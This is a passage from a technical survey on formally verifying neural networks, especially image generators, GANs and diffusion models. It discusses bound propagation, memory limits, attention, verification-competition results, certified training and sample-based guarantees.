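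Even that proof covers very little of what the GAN can generate. Cai and colleagues limited each of the GAN's four latent numbers to between −0.01 and 0.01. If the latent numbers follow a standard Gaussian, as they do in many GANs, about four random samples in a billion fall within these limits. Kumar and Goldstein's guarantee for BigGAN covered larger images, of 128 by 128 pixels, but it relied on random samples and applied to a smoothed version of the generator. Popular text-to-image systems often have billions of parameters and generate images with about a million pixels.

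### Looser bounds in deep networks and large sets

Interval arithmetic can give much looser bounds as a network gets deeper. Take two numbers *x* and *y*, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*x* − *y*)/2. The next layer adds and subtracts these results, which gives back *x* and *y*. Interval arithmetic bounds both intermediate values between −1 and 1, so it bounds their sum between −2 and 2, twice the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bound propagation gives exact bounds here because the weights cancel, but it introduces an error at every unstable ReLU, and later layers can magnify that error.

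The error grows with the size of the latent set. If a ReLU's input ranges from −*r* to *r*, the upper line equals *r*/2 at input 0, where the ReLU returns 0. Doubling the range doubles this gap, and a larger set also makes more ReLUs unstable. Close to a single latent vector, nearly every ReLU is stable and the network is almost linear, so a small box can be easy to verify even for a large network.

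*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests the new version of NNV on a small digit classifier. The tool proved that the label stays the same for all 25 test images, but its running time rose from 6 to 35 seconds when the permitted pixel change grew eightfold.

A larger set can also make a property false, which is easy to mistake for the effect of loose bounds. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, provide figures that help separate the two. Their system compresses a picture into a latent vector and sends it by radio. An attacker adds noise to the vector in transit. A decoder at the receiver then redraws the picture, and a classifier labels it. The property requires this label to match the clean picture's label for every permitted combination of attack noise, ordinary radio noise and blur in the original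 picture.

They tried to verify 300 such properties at three limits on the attacker's power, the highest ten times the lowest. Between the lowest and highest limits, NeuralSAT's proofs fell from 81 to 35, its counterexamples rose from 66 to 125, and undecided properties fell slightly, from 153 to 140. So most of the lost proofs were probably for properties that became false at the higher limit, which tighter bounds could not have proved.

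### The number of latent numbers

The same experiments show a very different pattern when the latent vector gets longer. The table gives NeuralSAT's results for three versions of the system, again with 300 properties each.

| Latent numbers | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

Le and colleagues' results support the claim that short latent vectors are easier to verify, but not their conclusion that short vectors are more secure. As the vectors got longer, the number of counterexamples hardly changed. Nearly all the properties that could no longer be proved became undecided, and they may well be true. The number of properties α,β-CROWN proved also fell sharply, from 98 to 13 to 1.

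These networks have about 160,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest car network, which suggests that the number of varying inputs matters more than network size. Splitting each latent number's range in half gives 65,536 boxes with 16 latent numbers, but about 18 billion billion with 64.

An image generator with a shorter latent vector covers less of the variety in real images. Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate of the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet photographs was 26, so 16 latent numbers would probably miss much of the variety in those photographs. In these experiments, most of the proofs already failed with 32 latent numbers. A user can still verify a few latent directions at a time and hold the rest fixed, but each proof then covers only a small part of the generator's output.

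### Memory for large images

Linear bound propagation finds limits for the neurons in a layer by carrying an expression for each one back through the network, and each expression can have a weight for every value in an earlier layer. A layer with 64 numbers for each pixel of a 64-by-64 image has 262,144 values, so a full table of weights between two such layers takes about 275 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The graphics card that most of the competition's tools used has 24 gigabytes of memory. For a 1,024-by-1,024 image, the table would take about 18 million gigabytes.

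Verifiers rarely build the whole table. They process neurons in batches, skip the stable ones, and use the fact that a value in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. But batching takes more time, and in a deep network the patches grow until they cover much of the image.

When sets are tracked forwards from the latent vector, a decoder with five inputs starts with only five directions, but each unstable ReLU usually adds another, and each direction has a value for every position in the image. The newest version of NNV can represent sets of short videos this way. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a classifier for four-frame videos of digits, and it proved 7 of 10 cases in about 36 seconds each. They report that memory use grows with the number of frames and their size.

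### Attention, normalisation and smooth functions

Splitting a ReLU into its two cases makes it exactly linear in each. Many modern generators also contain operations that stay nonlinear after any split, so splitting can reduce the approximation error but not remove it.

Attention is the main example. It lets each part of an image draw on information from other parts, and it decides how much by multiplying numbers that the network has computed from the image. Suppose two such numbers, *x* and *y*, each lie between −*r* and *r*. The best linear lower limits on their product are:

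***xy* ≥ *r*(*x* + *y*) − *r*² and *xy* ≥ −*r*(*x* + *y*) − *r*²**

At *x* = *y* = 0, both lower bounds equal −*r*², although the product is 0. Doubling the range therefore quadruples the error, whereas it only doubles the error of a ReLU. Attention then applies a softmax to the results, which uses exponentials and a division to turn them into shares that add up to 1. Each of these steps adds more error.

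Layer normalisation can cause a similar problem because it divides a network's values by a measure of their spread. If the verifier's lower limit on the spread is close to zero, the limit on the result becomes very large. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so a verifier can treat it as another weighted sum.

Cai and colleagues had a related failure when they added an aircraft's steering equations to their network. The equations contain a tangent, which becomes infinite at 90 degrees. α,β-CROWN supports tangents, but its initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the tangent's range became infinite and the verification failed. They had to switch to a slower method that tracks exact sets through the network.

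The competition's transformer problems show how small an attention network has to be for current tools to verify it. The two classifiers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. They label only about 60% of small colour photographs correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

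A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs caution because the designers had removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "the property holds" would also get a nearly perfect score. On the slanted digits, ACT found only one of the eight counterexamples and gave seven wrong answers.

### Wrong answers

A long and complicated calculation gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. The competition's counts of incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't directly measure unsoundness. Agate had the most, 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 came from a single set of problems about sentences. SobolBox had two, both from the car generators, where it otherwise appeared to do as well as the best sound tools.

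Vibecheck finished second with no wrong answers. Two people built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. This shows how quickly people can now build a competitive verifier, but users need a way to check such a program other than reading its code.

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly. But the organisers still check the output with rounded arithmetic, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the software that runs the network.

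Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid the problem by constructing networks whose properties are true by design. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs with the same input *s*, such as:

**ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s)**

This difference can never be negative, but for *s* between −1 and 1 the best linear bounds give a lower bound of −0.25, because they treat the two ReLUs separately. If a network adds 0.1 to the difference, its output is always at least 0.1, yet the lower bound is −0.15, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. The property still holds for an average of thousands of such pairs, each with its own input, but it is much harder to prove.

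Another construction starts with layers that map the whole input set to a single point, then adds a network of any size. This resembles a generator that draws the same image for every latent vector. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances, as well as a programming bug.

Before trusting a certificate for a large generator pipeline, users can run the same tool on a network of similar size and design for which they already know the correct answer. They should include false properties, since a tool that approves everything would pass a test made only of true ones. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

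### Training a network to be easy to verify

Another option is to change the network through certified training, which optimizes a classifier for tight bounds as well as correct answers. The competition includes six image classifiers trained this way. The table shows two of them, both for the same dataset of small colour photographs.

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct labels | Correct labels with a proof |
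|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Training for the larger change reduced ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Widening the network trained for the smaller change raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the share of images with a proof to 60.3%, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

Generators might not suffer the same loss as these classifiers, but there is reason to expect a similar one. Images that vary less tend to give tighter bounds, so a decoder trained for tight bounds could produce blurrier or more uniform images. Anyone who verifies such a decoder should compare its images with those of the original decoder, because the proof doesn't apply to the original, which may produce better images.

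### Long chains and diffusion models

A diffusion model adds a difficulty because it runs a network many times to draw one image. This problem has already come up in work on vehicle control, where a camera image determines the steering, the steering changes the position, and the new position determines the next image. To show that a vehicle stays safe, a verifier has to follow this loop for many rounds.

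The earlier approach to the taxiing aircraft divided the possible positions and headings into cells and bounded the steering command for each cell. It then used those bounds separately to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and so lost track of which steering command belonged to which position. Cai and colleagues preserved this link by joining the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one calculation (composition). They also put several rounds of the loop into the same calculation before rounding the result up to whole cells (unrolling).

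The old method computed a set of 661 cells that the aircraft could still occupy after the system settled. Composition reduced the set to 383 cells, and composition with two rounds to 240.

The braking car shows why the rounding matters. The cells are 0.6 metres long, and the car in the slowest, most distant ones moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a control cycle of 0.05 seconds. A car at the near edge of its cell can therefore just enter the next one. The verifier must then treat every position in that cell as possible, including its near edge, and this repeats until the supposed position reaches the obstacle. With one round at a time, the verifier proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. With two rounds it proved 384, and with three it proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

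Cai and colleagues stopped at three rounds because the combined network became too slow to verify. They then reduced the number of control decisions from 20 to 5 per second. The car braked slightly worse, and the number of cells with crashes rose by 4.4%, but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. Composition and unrolling make the computation easier but don't change the property, which was already easy to state because it concerns the car's distance and speed rather than the look of the image.

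Diffusion models make this kind of chain much longer because they often take 20 to 50 steps to remove the noise. Each step adds another copy of the network to the calculation, and each copy can be far larger than the car GAN. The diffusion models that Giacomarra and colleagues verified took only six steps and produced paths, not images. No verifier appears to have proved any property of a text-to-image diffusion model.

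The noise is also a large input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels starts from 12,288 random numbers. Some versions add fresh noise at every step, which adds more than 600,000 inputs over 50 steps. Latent diffusion models run these steps on a compressed image, then use a decoder to produce the final picture. Verifying the decoder alone would avoid the repeated steps, but in Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, the decoder still takes 16,384 numbers as input and contains attention and smooth functions.

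Guidance towards a text description makes the bounds looser still. Many systems run the network twice at each step, once with the description and once without, and amplify the difference. At a typical strength of 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the output with the description minus 6.5 times the output without it. If the verifier bounds the two outputs separately, each to within the same error, the error bound on the result is 14 times as large. Bounding them jointly would remove part of this increase, because both runs start from the same noisy image.

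Text also makes the property harder to choose. A box around one distance has a clear meaning, but there is no natural box around "a red car in the rain". One possible approach comes from the competition's sentence problems, whose designers generated many variants of each sentence, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, but the networks had only about 4,000 parameters. A box built this way can leave out variants that nobody generated, and it contains lists of numbers that no sentence produces. A counterexample for an image generator might therefore be an input that no typed description produces.

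### Splitting the proof at the image

Verifying a large pipeline in parts reduces memory use. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this with two proofs:

1. The first proof shows that every image from *Z* lies in some set *S*. This is the guarantee.
2. The second proof assumes only that an image lies in *S* and shows that the classifier labels it 7.

The two proofs together show that the original property holds, and neither needs both networks in memory. If someone retrains the generator, they can reuse the second proof as long as they prove the guarantee again for the new version.

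The hard part is choosing *S*. If *S* is a separate range for each pixel, it contains images that the generator never produces, like the black image that made the proof fail for the two-pixel decoder. *S* therefore has to record how the pixels depend on each other, and for a realistic image the verifier has to find thousands of these dependencies. A published method from the NeuralSAT project applies this kind of reasoning to neural networks.

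Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the computation easier and could also help with choosing which property to verify. If *S* is a set that people can understand, such as all images within a small distance of a reference, then a proof that the decoder's images lie in *S* would be a useful guarantee about image quality. But the set that makes the second proof easiest may have no clear meaning to a person.

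### Properties that compare networks

The competition's new property language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can be used to state properties of several networks at once. Four of the 2026 problem sets exist only in this language, and α,β-CROWN settled all 200 of their problems. For generators, the language could express the requirement that a compressed version draws nearly the same image as the original for every latent vector in a set. Proving this would not require a reference photograph. However, the language helps only with the choice of property. The verifier still has to bound both networks, which takes about twice as much computation as bounding one.

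Tumlin and colleagues study a common form of compression that rounds a network's weights to save memory. Their method takes a range for each weight and proves that the answer holds for every network whose weights fall within those ranges. On a digit classifier, it proved the label for 69 of 100 images when the weights in one layer could change by 0.2%, about the rounding error of 8-bit numbers, compared with 13 for an older method. Applied to a decoder, the same calculation could bound how much rounding changes the image. However, the method becomes slow when many weights vary, and it does not yet model the whole-number arithmetic that compressed networks often use. The tool also does not support attention, and its developers list autoencoders as future work.

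In the radio system of Le and colleagues, limits on the attacker's power determine the size of the box around the latent vector, so nobody has to guess an ε to choose the input set. The condition on the output still concerns only the label, though. Le and colleagues show decoded pictures with heavy, visible distortion that the verifier had correctly certified, because the classifier still recognised the object.

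### Guarantees from samples

For networks too large for a sound proof, NNV has a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on random inputs and trains a simpler model to predict the outputs. It then measures the simpler model's errors on fresh inputs and enlarges that model's output set enough to cover almost all of these errors. Finally, it checks whether the enlarged set meets the condition.

Tumlin and colleagues applied this to a small object detector from the competition. Using 9,230 random inputs to measure the errors, they checked each of three properties in about two minutes. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. Unlike a certificate, this guarantee allows some inputs to break the property, and it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

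The mode makes verification easier because the computation it needs depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, not on how many of its ReLUs are unstable. A large generator that takes five seconds per image could produce 9,230 images in about 13 hours on one machine. But the method still needs a condition that a program can check, and its memory use grows with the number of outputs. It is therefore better suited to a few scores computed from the image than to a million pixels.
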